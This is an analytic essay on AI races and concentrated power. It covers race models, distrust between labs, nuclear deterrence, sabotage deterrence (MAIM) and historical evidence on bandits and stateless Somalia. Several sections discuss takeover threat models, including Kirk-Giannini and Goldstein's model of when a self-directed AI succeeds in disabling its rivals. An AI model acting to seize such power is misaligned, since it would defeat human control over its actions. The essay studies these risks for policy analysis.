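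A team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.2 scores 0.5 and beats a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6, which scores 0.3. The chance of disaster is then 80%, instead of 40% if the safer team had won.

Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

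In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own, and all choose the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × enmity, so the team gains *ε* × *s* × enmity/*µ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins, the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The cost is therefore *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

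*s* = *µ*/(*n* × enmity),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 1 would each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five such teams would choose 0.2.

Teams behave differently if they know more. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety more the weaker it is, because it has little hope of winning otherwise. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A narrow lead therefore leads to a dangerous AI. With *µ* at 1, the formulas give the following chances of disaster:

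| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely in every column. Ignorance is always safest, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. But making private knowledge public can reduce the risk when enmity is low and cutting corners gives a large advantage, as in the rows with an enmity of 0.5.

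The risk also falls as *µ* rises, because skill then matters more than haste. With a high enough *µ*, extra teams can make the race safer if each knows only its own capability. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

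In 2013, the three researchers thought AI teams were close to the case with no information, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Leading companies can now compare their public models, which is closer to the case with public information, and they are close enough to one another for the leader to feel pressure. Unreleased models make these comparisons less certain.

The model supports a single controller less strongly than it seems. In the model, a team with no rivals has nothing to gain from haste, so it takes every precaution and never causes a disaster. A real monopolist could still miscalculate or be careless, like a dictator who wants a military AI ready for a national holiday. The model therefore measures only the danger that competition adds. It also assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome and that precautions always slow a team down, which isn't true of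 precautions that make a product more reliable and easier to sell.

Teams can also reduce the risk without merging. In the top row of the table, two separate teams take every precaution when they know nothing about capabilities and dislike each other only moderately. Besides joint projects, Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between rivals and sharing discoveries.

### Companies that trust no rival

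Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Coxon said the companies race because they don't trust their rivals.

Distrust can start a race even between companies that have no ill will toward each other. Suppose a company thinks its own AI would be safe with a probability of 0.8 and a rival's with 0.5. It doesn't care who gets the credit, so its enmity is 0. It still thinks that winning would raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.3, so it is willing to give up a little safety to stay ahead. If the rival also thinks its own AI is the safer one, they can't both be right, but both will cut corners, and each will then see new evidence that the other is careless.

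Coxon's account is valuable because it comes from someone who worked at one of the companies, but it is one person's explanation of other people's motives. It doesn't show how much safety the companies have given up, or what they would do if they trusted one another. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists other reasons for the race, including profit, national security and the human tendency to see oneself as doing good. A referee whom all the companies trusted might be enough to slow them down if distrust is the main cause, but if the main cause is profit, they would need someone with the power to make them stop.

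People often describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concludes that global coordination is the only solution to such games. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing isn't in a racer's own interest because the risks are so large and people may overestimate the rewards. Racing also makes opponents more likely to race, so a state that speeds up may bring about the contest it feared. If this is right, a well-informed government might slow down without a ruler to compel it. Coxon's companies would then be making a mistake, which is easier to correct than a prisoner's dilemma, though racing would remain dangerous until they corrected it.

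### Fighting over the steering wheel

Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, argues that the contest to control powerful AI could cause a catastrophe before anyone builds it. He compares humanity to passengers fighting over a steering wheel, who may crash before it matters where any of them wanted to go. A state that merely believed its rival was close to building such an AI might launch a pre-emptive strike. It would then make little difference how benevolent the winner would have been, because the danger comes from the struggle for control.

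Young's model treats AI development as a game that states and companies play over and over. In each round they decide whether to cooperate and whether to share what they know. They benefit from their own progress and from shared knowledge, and they lose security as their rivals advance. Cooperation can last if the future matters enough to them. Suppose a developer gets 6 per round by cooperating, or 10 once by cheating and then 2 per round as punishment. If *δ* is the value of the next round relative to the present one, cooperation is worthwhile when

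*δ* ≥ (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5.

Sharing helps sustain cooperation because the shared knowledge becomes more valuable to each member as others add to it. Young proposes that developers register large training runs in advance, share their models within a consortium and face automatic penalties if they cheat. He puts the chance that a developer cheats at 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the product of audit frequency, penalty severity and the time between agreed milestones. If *k* is 9, each developer has a 10% chance of cheating, but the chance that at least one of five independent developers cheats is 41%, so the unilateralist's curse still applies under fairly strict policing.

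Young's mathematical argument is weaker than the metaphor. His proof relies on a theorem that assumes everyone can see what everyone else does, but in his model audits catch only 80% of the cheats they examine. Cooperation in a repeated game also depends on the threat of later punishment, which a developer who expects to gain a decisive advantage has no reason to fear, and that is when cooperation matters most. The equations leave out wars and pre-emptive strikes, so they give conditions for cooperation without estimating how likely a crash is. Young acknowledges that a company might hide a small training run and that rival blocs might never join the same consortium.

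His metaphor still exposes a gap in the case for a competent controller, because anyone who proposes putting one actor in charge has to explain how that actor would take the wheel from the others. Suppose a candidate has a 90% chance of being good, and good and bad rulers are still worth 100 and −100. The candidate is worth 80 on average once in power, compared with 60 for having no ruler. If the struggle to install the candidate has a 25% chance of ending in a catastrophe worth 0, the attempt is worth only 0.75 × 80 = 60, the same as having no ruler.

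## Whether disorder favours whoever moves fastest

Disorder might avoid catastrophe and still end with one actor in control. People who want a competent controller often argue that it will. They see a world in which nobody can stop anyone else as a stage that ends when one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage. They expect the winner to be whoever moved fastest and had the fewest scruples, since anyone who stopped to test a system or consult other people would have fallen behind. If they are right, refusing to choose a ruler means that whoever wins this race will rule.

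Parts of this argument could be true without the rest. Disorder might last, or it might end in extinction with no winner. Someone fast but not ruthless might also win.

### Protection agencies and new kinds of power

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick gave an older account of how one power emerges from anarchy. He imagined people without a government who pay private agencies to protect them and settle their disputes. Sooner or later, clients of two agencies quarrel and the agencies disagree about who is right. If the agencies fight and one usually wins, the loser's clients move to the winner. If each wins near its own headquarters, people move house or change agency until each agency has a territory to itself. If the two are evenly matched and fight often, they agree to obey a common judge so that they can stop fighting. In every case, nearly everyone in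 an area ends up under one system of enforcement, although nobody set out to create a state.

Nozick thought protection was unlike most goods because its value depends on how strong other people's protection is. The second-best bodyguard is little use against the best one. Customers therefore move to the strongest protection agency, which makes it stronger. The same could happen with AI that defends computer networks, if only the best system can keep out the best attacker, and a company could become dominant without attacking anyone.

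Nozick's story is more comforting than the modern argument in two ways. His agencies need customers, and an agency that robbed its own clients would lose them, so the most ruthless agency does not win. Several agencies can also survive side by side in separate territories, much as states do. With AI, such coexistence would depend on whether distance and borders still protected anyone.

Herd doubts that any such balance would last. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, he argues that superhuman AI could rapidly create new kinds of power, which no earlier kind of power could do. An ordinary gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, whereas AI, he suggests, is like a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb. The AI's owner could use it to build better AI and to invent weapons that nobody else has prepared for. Rivals cannot settle into a balance while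 the rules and their abilities keep changing, so "defectors win" and the most vicious survive.

A defender has to be ready for every kind of weapon, because an attacker needs only one that works. If AI makes 20 new kinds possible, and the chance of an adequate defence against each is an independent 95%, the chance of an adequate defence against all 20 is only about 36%. Herd thinks that preventing their development would require monitoring computers and factories as closely as Bostrom's freedom tags would monitor people, which would bring back the concentrated power that spreading AI was supposed to avoid.

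He makes this argument about future AI that can improve itself and invent superweapons. He thinks wide access to today's open-weight models probably makes the world safer. He also accepts that the threat of mutual destruction might keep the peace for a while, and that better AI might help rivals cooperate. But he wants anyone who hopes to distribute the power of advanced AI to explain how it would stay distributed.

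That is a reasonable request, but defectors win only if a first strike works. If it fails and everyone else retaliates, they lose.

### Lag, attack and defence

Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, have built a simple model of when a first strike works. Their actors are AI systems pursuing their own goals, but we can apply the same arithmetic to companies or states that use such systems. The model has four lengths of time:

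- Takeoff time is how long an AI takes, once it exists, to become free to act and able to attack or defend.
- Lag is how much later the second AI begins its takeoff than the first.
- Attack time is how long an AI then needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables an undefended rival.
- Defence time is how long it needs to prepare a defence.

The leader can strike after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The second AI is safe after the lag, plus its own takeoff time, plus its defence time. Takeoff time is the same for both, so it cancels out, and one power prevails when

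attack time < lag + defence time.

A defender that prepares exactly as fast as the attacker still loses, because it started later.

Nobody knows these times exactly, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation. They give two examples, which we can read as days:

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that one power prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
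| 60 (±3) | 6 (±1) | 3 (±1) | almost 1 |
| 15 (±3) | 30 (±3) | 3 (±1) | about 0.003 |

In the first example, the leader needs 6 days to attack and the second AI needs 63 days to be safe. The leader has 57 days to spare, with a standard deviation of only √(9 + 1 + 1), or about 3.3 days. In the second example, the defender is ready after 18 days on average and the attack takes 30. The leader is 12 days too slow, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 days, so it wins only about 3 times in 1,000.

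People who can't estimate the times may still be able to rank them. If attack time is shorter than either the lag or the defence time, the leader wins however short the other is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to be months and the other times to be days, and who is 92% confident that attack time is not the longest. The chance that one power prevails is then at least 92%. It could be higher, because the leader can also win when attack time is the longest. For example, a 10-day attack succeeds against a lag of 6 days and a defence time of 5, which add up to 11 days.

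The simple model rests on eight assumptions. There are only two AIs, one can only attack and the other can only defend, both act as soon as they can, and both know which is ahead. An attack succeeds if and only if the defence is unfinished. There is one round of conflict, each side chooses without knowing what the other has chosen, and they can't bargain to avoid fighting.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the assumptions about numbers, roles, automatic behaviour and knowledge of who is ahead. If the leader can choose whether to attack, its decision depends heavily on how bad a failed attack would be. A leader that values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0 should attack only if its chance of success is above 60%. But if failure is no worse than peace, it should attack whenever it has any chance of success.

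Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks. An AI that might be in second place has to worry that a rival is already preparing to strike, so it has more reason to defend itself. Having more rivals discourages attacks too, because the attacker must defeat all of them to become the only power. If it has an independent 80% chance against each of five rivals, it has only a 33% chance of defeating all five. The chances might not be independent, though, since a weapon that worked against one rival could work against the others.

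They keep the assumption about bargaining because, if the second AI offered concessions in return for peace, the leader would still gain by attacking after it had received them. An agreement could last if the leader had more to gain from trade than from victory, which seems more likely between countries that make different things than between AIs that can each make everything.

Herd would reject the assumption that a finished defence works for ever. If AI keeps producing new weapons, the second actor has to finish a new defence in time for each one. Even at the favourable odds of the second example, the leader would have about a 26% chance of winning at least one of 100 independent rounds.

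### When better technology helps the defender

Herd's opponent in their debate, cousin_it, argues that a takeover gets harder as everyone's technology improves. In the model, this is true if progress shortens defence time or the lag by enough to outweigh faster attacks, but not if it speeds up attack and defence equally and leaves the lag unchanged.

If the attack and defence times in the second example halve, to 15 and 1.5 days, but the lag stays at 15 days, the defender is ready after 16.5 days, which is slightly too late on average. The leader's chance of winning rises from 0.3% to about 63%, although the technology speeds up attack and defence equally. If the lag and all the uncertainties halve too, the chance returns to 0.3%. So cousin_it's claim depends partly on what causes the lag. AI might shorten a lag caused by slow research, but it would do less to shorten one caused by building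 power stations or waiting for permits.

Computer security shows how progress could eventually favour defence. An attack on a program works if the attacker knows of a flaw that the defender has not repaired. Suppose the program has ten flaws and each side finds one at random. The attack works 90% of the time, because the two sides have probably found different flaws. If each side finds nine, the attack still works 90% of the time, because it fails only when both have missed the same flaw. If each finds all ten, the attack never works. The defender gains little until it can find nearly every flaw that the attacker can.

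AI may become good enough to do this for software, but probably not for a threat like a new virus. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves recommend automated tools for finding and repairing flaws. These tools would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to take power from people.

### What a lag of a few months is worth

Whether a lag of a given length matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If a capability doubles at regular intervals, the ratio between the leader and a follower is

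2^(lag ÷ doubling time),

which is 2 multiplied by itself once for each doubling that the leader completes during the lag. With steady exponential growth, a fixed lag therefore keeps the ratio constant. If the doublings come faster and faster, more of them fit into the same lag and the ratio widens, even though the follower is no further behind in months.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that models' time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models in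 early December. Epoch AI reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October.

At METR's rate, a lag of three months means a ratio of about 1.8 and a lag of six and a half months means about 3.5. If the leading model had a time horizon of 27 hours, which is the longest that METR reports for public models, the followers would have horizons of about 15 and 8 hours. This assumes that cybersecurity skills double as fast as the software skills METR measured. The ratios change quickly with the doubling time:

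| Doubling time | Ratio at a lag of 3 months | Ratio at a lag of 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 months | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 1.8 months | 3.2 | 12 |
| 0.9 months | 10 | 149 |

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic using its own AI in research, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. If better AI makes its owner's research faster, a leader can extend its lead over rivals who work just as hard.

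Bostrom once illustrated this with two projects six months apart. Each needs nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that does most of the work of improving itself, then three more to reach superintelligence. The leader reaches superintelligence after 12 months, but the follower reaches the self-improvement stage only after 15, so a lead that looked modest has become overwhelming. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape of the takeoff makes no difference in their model, because only attack time, defence time and lag matter. They accept that it could make a difference if an attack's chance of success depends on how capable each side is, which seems more realistic.

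A lag could also matter more outside computing. If AI sped up all technological progress tenfold, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers likely, a three-month lag would equal two and a half years of progress at the old rate. A follower would face weapons that much more advanced than its own, provided that the leader could build them in time.

These ratios don't measure power. An AI that can handle tasks 1.8 times as long does not make a country's army 1.8 times as strong, and a country that is behind but has more chips could run more copies of its weaker model. A small lead can matter more than the ratio indicates if only the leader can find a flaw that gives access to a rival's network, and less if both sides can find one.

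Time horizons may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI, and finds that models complete much shorter tasks in that work. At an 80% success rate, the length of tasks AI could do inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's figures implied. If the practical doubling time is twice METR's, the ratios are 1.3 and 1.9.

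The lags could overstate or understate the leader's advantage. They show how far behind someone using a freely available model is, and the second-best company is probably closer to the leader than that. But Raschka compared public models, and Anthropic had three internal ones that were better than anything the public had seen. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the speed-up becomes clear only when the internal models are included. If the leader's best unreleased model is three months ahead of its public one, the open-weight lag is six months and the ratio is 3.2. Followers may also have unreleased models, so the true lead could be smaller.

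### Catching up by copying

Developers who are behind can copy some of the leaders' progress through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). One American official called this the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

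Distillation keeps followers close only to the models that a leader sells. If a company used its best model internally for six months before releasing it, a follower who copied it on the day of release would still be six months behind. A company that feared copying would have good reason to release less, which would make its lead longer and harder to see.

Espionage could reach the unreleased models as well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts think it would make any advantage short-lived. If a spy stole the leader's best model every four months, the spy's side would never be much more than four months behind. That side would still need chips to run the model, and with a tenth of the leader's chips it could run only a tenth as many copies. It would also need to put the model to use before the leader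 could attack.

Theft makes a single winner less likely, but it helps actors who are willing to steal catch up and leaves scrupulous ones behind.

### Whether nuclear weapons would keep the world divided

Even a state that fell far behind might be safe if it had nuclear weapons. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to let one state conquer another that can destroy its cities. He thinks nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state can use them on its enemy's population without defeating its army first. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. An economic boom or a swarm of advanced drones would not give its enemies a way round those weapons.

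To escape this threat, the leader would have to destroy virtually all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A disarming strike involves thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. If there were 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that they all worked would be about 37%. Even a superintelligence could not confidently estimate a strike's chance of success, because it would have no real tests to learn from.

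Even without advanced AI, the weaker side could also make the attacker's task harder. It could cut its command systems off from outside networks, add decoys, and hide missile submarines in lakes such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai. Commanders could choose a plan by tossing a coin in private, and no AI could predict the result without information it lacks. If the enemy had a perfect missile shield, a state could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's cities along drug-smuggling routes.

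In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, such measures lengthen attack time and make failure far worse. Suppose again that victory is worth 100 and peace 60, but that a failed attack brings nuclear retaliation worth −1,000. The leader should then attack only if its chance of success is above 1,060/1,100, or about 96%, up from 60% in the earlier example.

Fearon's case depends on AI's abilities having some limits. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a rival's leaders, though he doubts nuclear weapons would then be among our five biggest problems. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility that the first superintelligence would bring a "wonder weapon" able to disable enemy command systems. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like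 gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. They add that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to conceive of.

Fearon answers that if we assume AI can do anything physics permits, no policy can protect us, and nobody should race to build it because no government could be trusted with it. This is a good argument against racing, but it does not show that AI will lack such abilities. His case is strongest for the next few years, when a leader would be only months ahead and would still have to build its weapons in factories, and weaker for a leader that has had a superintelligence for a decade.

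Nuclear weapons also protect less than they seem to. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of escalation, so the side that cares more can beat the side with the larger army. A government might risk nuclear war to prevent an invasion, but probably not to avenge a damaged data centre. A leader in AI could therefore gain control of the technology through a series of small acts, none serious enough for its rivals to risk nuclear war. Most states have no nuclear weapons, and the weapons don't protect a state that has them from an insider who uses AI to take over its government.

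Fearon accepts that the countermeasures carry their own dangers. Bombs hidden in foreign cities and missiles that nobody can recall would make an accident worse. According to Rendall and colleagues, even groundless fears of a disarming strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Nuclear weapons might therefore prevent one actor from winning but make a disaster for everyone more likely.

### Deterrence by sabotage

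In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another way to stop the fastest mover. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage from AI would sabotage the rival's project, perhaps starting with cyberattacks and moving on to physical attacks on data centres if those failed. If every state expected this, none would gain much by rushing ahead. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes two other parts of their strategy, preventing the uncontrolled spread of dangerous AI capabilities and making sure rivals don't reach superintelligence first.

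If rivals could reliably use sabotage to delay the leader by as long as they lag behind, they would cancel its lead. They would first have to notice the danger in time. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to monitor American AI development closely and competently. It adds that China would have no reason to prefer a superintelligence that escaped American control to one that served America, so either could justify an attack. But even with privileged access, METR needed 11 weeks to estimate how fast a single company was improving. Spies might have watched for longer, but they would probably see less and would have to persuade their government to act.

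The sabotage would also have to work, and Rendall and colleagues report disagreement about whether cyberattacks would be enough. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that appears harmless, and they point out that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might take that risk again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself rapidly.

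Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this possibility weakens the case for the United States to race. People who want it to race usually assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. If both assumptions are true, China has a powerful reason to launch the pre-emptive strike that Young feared.

MAIM also fits awkwardly with nuclear deterrence. Herd expects any leader to sabotage its rivals on the advice of its own AI. He thinks a close contest might last only between the United States and China, because nuclear weapons would deter the sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang need nuclear weapons not to deter sabotage, because otherwise a follower could not stop the leader. But then the leader can sabotage the follower too, probably with better tools. Sabotage keeps the contest close only if the leading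 project is easier to slow down than the one behind it.

Disorder may favour the follower over the leader in AI while the technology depends on huge data centres that are easy to find and hard to protect, because the leader has to keep them running and the follower only has to interrupt them. This advantage would shrink if software improvements let the leader manage with smaller sites, or if the leader's AI became much better at defending networks than the follower's was at breaking into them.

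### What disorder is worth if it may not last

The first calculation of the break-even probability gave a world with no ruler a value of 60, as though it would stay that way. It is better to treat disorder as a lottery with several possible endings. The following chances are invented:

| How disorder ends | Chance | Value | Contribution to *N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't, and several powers last | 50% | 60 | 30 |
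| Extinction | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| A good winner takes control | 15% | 100 | 15 |
| A bad winner takes control | 15% | −100 | −15 |

The value of having no ruler, *N*, falls from 60 to 30. With good and bad rulers still worth 100 and −100, the break-even probability of a good ruler falls from 0.8 to (30 + 100)/200, or 0.65. People who thought a proposed ruler had a 70% chance of being good should now accept, though they should have refused before.

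The table gives the winner an equal chance of being good or bad, but the fastest-mover argument implies the odds are uneven. If *q* is the chance that the winner is good, and the chance that somebody wins stays at 30%, the value of having no ruler is 30 + 0.3 × (200*q* − 100), or 60*q*, and the break-even probability is 0.5 + 0.3*q*. If one winner in five would be good, the value of having no ruler is 12 and the break-even probability is 0.56. If four in five would be good, the figures are 48 and 0.74.

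How low *q* should be is unclear. Speed alone is weak evidence of character, since a company may lead because it has more chips or better researchers. Ruthlessness matters more if a scrupulous leader declines to use its advantage and the opportunity passes to the next actor. Suppose five actors gain the ability to seize control one after another, and each has an independent 20% chance of being willing to do it. The chance that one of them seizes control is about 67%, and any actor that does will be one of the willing ones. But a willing actor need not be malevolent, since it might act out of fear of what the next one would do.

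The case for appointing a ruler early also depends on choosing a better ruler than the race would produce. If a proposed ruler were no more likely to be good than the eventual winner, one-actor control would be worth 200*q* − 100 and disorder 60*q*. The ruler would be better only if *q* were above 100/140, or about 0.71. Below that, waiting makes sense even though it may end badly, because half the time nobody wins and several powers remain. A government that gains control by winning the AI race is itself the winner, so it has little claim to be the safer choice.

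The argument is stronger if the worst rulers are very bad. With a bad ruler worth −1,000, the break-even probability is 0.96 if disorder lasts. In the lottery, a bad winner is also worth −1,000, so having no ruler is worth 30 + 15 − 150 = −105, and the break-even probability falls to 895/1,100, or about 0.81.

The 50% chance that several powers last may be too high. If the chance of somebody gaining a decisive advantage were a constant 3% a year, a world of several powers would have only about a 5% chance of lasting a century, and it would almost certainly end eventually. Herd expects something similar, because defections that remain possible will happen eventually. For several powers to last, the annual risk has to keep falling. If it starts at 3% and falls by a tenth every year, the chance that nobody ever wins is about 74%. Better defences could lower the risk like this, but a steady supply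 of new weapons would keep it high.

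## What history shows about anarchy, tyranny and dominance

The values in the calculations so far were invented, and nobody can measure them for AI. But people have lived without a ruler, under a predatory ruler, and beside a dominant power, and researchers have tried to find out how they fared.

### Why a bandit might settle down

In the 1920s, a Chinese warlord called Feng Yu-hsiang taxed the people in his territory heavily and used his army to defeat a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Most people there apparently preferred Feng, even though he robbed them continually while roving bandits soon moved on. Olson (1993) tried to explain why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*.

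A roving bandit takes everything, because anything he leaves will go to the next bandit, and people who expect this produce very little. A "stationary bandit" who keeps other thieves out can collect more in the long run by taking only a share each year, which leaves his victims a reason to work. He also gains by keeping order and providing other public goods. If he takes a third of his subjects' income, he gains from spending another dollar on them as long as it raises that income by more than three dollars.

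He does all this out of self-interest. He raises taxes until a higher rate would bring in less money because people would work less. If that rate is one third, the last dollar he collects shrinks national income by three dollars, which costs him a dollar in tax, so he breaks even. A ruling majority that also earned a third of the national income would lose another dollar in earnings, so it would choose a lower rate.

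Olson's stationary bandit restrains himself only if he needs what his subjects produce and expects to stay in power long enough to collect it. A ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it, and becomes a roving bandit again.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that the stationary bandit theory treats the ruler as a kind of profit-maximiser, and gives Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Both were clearly stationary, yet they starved millions of the people whose work they depended on. Depending on their subjects' work therefore restrains rulers who mainly want revenue, but may not restrain those who want to remake society.

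### Taxes and plunder in eastern Congo

Eastern Congo is a good place to test the theory, because the government has lost control of large areas to armed groups that sometimes tax villages and sometimes loot them. For *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018), surveyors reconstructed what these groups had done each year since 1995 in 239 villages and their 411 mining sites. Some groups resembled small states. In 2017, one taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages, held censuses, punished theft and had its own anthem.

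The study uses two price rises that had nothing to do with Congolese politics. In 2000, demand for a new Sony games console helped push the price of coltan, a mineral used in electronics, from $90 to $590 per kilogram, after which the price collapsed. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006. Coltan is bulky and hard to hide, so an armed group can tax it at the mine. Miners can easily hide gold, so an armed group has to tax the villages where they live and spend their money.

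Armed groups behaved much as the theory predicts. They first fought over the coltan, and the share of coltan areas attacked rose by 65 percentage points in 2000. Then they settled at the mines, taxed the output and provided protection. When the price of gold rose, they settled in the villages instead, where they set up more elaborate taxes, with officials to collect them.

Sánchez de la Sierra measured villagers' welfare with an index that combined records of cattle purchases, weddings and migration. Welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher under a militia than with no settled group, and 0.32 higher under units of the Congolese army. It was no higher under groups that represented outside interests. In a second estimate, based on which groups withdrew after a peace agreement, the benefit of a militia was 0.71 standard deviations, and there was again no measured benefit from an outside group.

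He takes this as a sign that an armed group's aims matter, since militias and the army are supposed to serve the population. His figures make that explanation doubtful. The benefit came from large regional militias, which villagers regarded as legitimate in only 20% of cases, about the same share as for the outside groups. Villagers trusted small village militias in 75% of cases, but these had no clear effect on welfare, and he suspects they were too weak to protect anyone. A ruler's competence may have mattered as much as good intentions.

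The study's main weakness is that it relies on memory. Some villagers were recalling events from nearly twenty years earlier, and they remembered local prices so unreliably that the study used American prices instead.

*Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a stationary bandit loses his tax base but keeps his weapons. In 2009, about 30,000 Congolese and UN troops set out to remove at most 4,000 fighters of the FDLR, a Rwandan rebel group, from an area that included the Basile chiefdom. The rebels had charged each household there about $65 a year, a heavy tax for people so poor. But they also ran courts, and armed groups attacked their villages half as often as other villages.

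The army took over most of the villages without a fight but did not secure them, and the FDLR rebels moved into a nearby forest. A village's chance of an FDLR attack in a given year then rose from 7% to 24% and stayed high for four or five years. The rebels mostly stole things and avoided villages where soldiers were present, so revenge doesn't seem to explain the attacks. One villager said that armed men who don't control a village for long prefer to pillage, because "there is nothing for them to save".

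The estimate relies on people's recall and on only 18 villages in Basile, so the exact increase is uncertain, but its direction fits the theory well. It also suggests that weakening a bad ruler without disarming him can be dangerous. Giving rebels places in the army, as the peace agreement did, seems to have been safer at first, since it didn't increase violence in the villages it affected. But others learned from the agreement that rebels are rewarded, and new armed groups formed.

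### Somalia without a state

If stationary bandits are usually better than roving ones, people should suffer when a state collapses. Leeson (2007), in *Better off stateless*, argued that Somalis had instead gained. Siad Barre's dictatorship, which fell in 1991, had made gossip a capital offence, seized land for its allies and spent less than 1% of national income on economic and social services. Leeson compared its last five years with 2000–2005 on every indicator for which he could find data:

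| Indicator | 1985–1990 | 2000–2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person (international dollars) | 836 | 600 | Unclear |
| Life expectancy (years) | 46.0 | 48.5 | Better |
| One-year-olds immunised against measles | 30% | 40% | Better |
| One-year-olds immunised against tuberculosis | 31% | 50% | Better |
| Physicians per 100,000 people | 3.4 | 4 | Better |
| Babies with low birth weight | 16% | 0.3% | Better |
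| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 | Better |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 births | 1,600 | 1,100 | Better |
| Access to clean water | 29% | 29% | Same |
| Access to sanitation | 18% | 26% | Better |
| Access to a health facility | 28% | 54.8% | Better |
| Extreme poverty | 60% | 43.2% | Better |
| Radios per 1,000 people | 4 | 98.5 | Better |
| Telephones per 1,000 people | 1.9 | 14.9 | Better |
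| Televisions per 1,000 people | 1.2 | 3.7 | Better |
| Deaths from measles | 8,000 | 5,598 | Better |
| Adult literacy | 24% | 19.2% | Worse |
| School enrolment | 12.9% | 7.5% | Worse |

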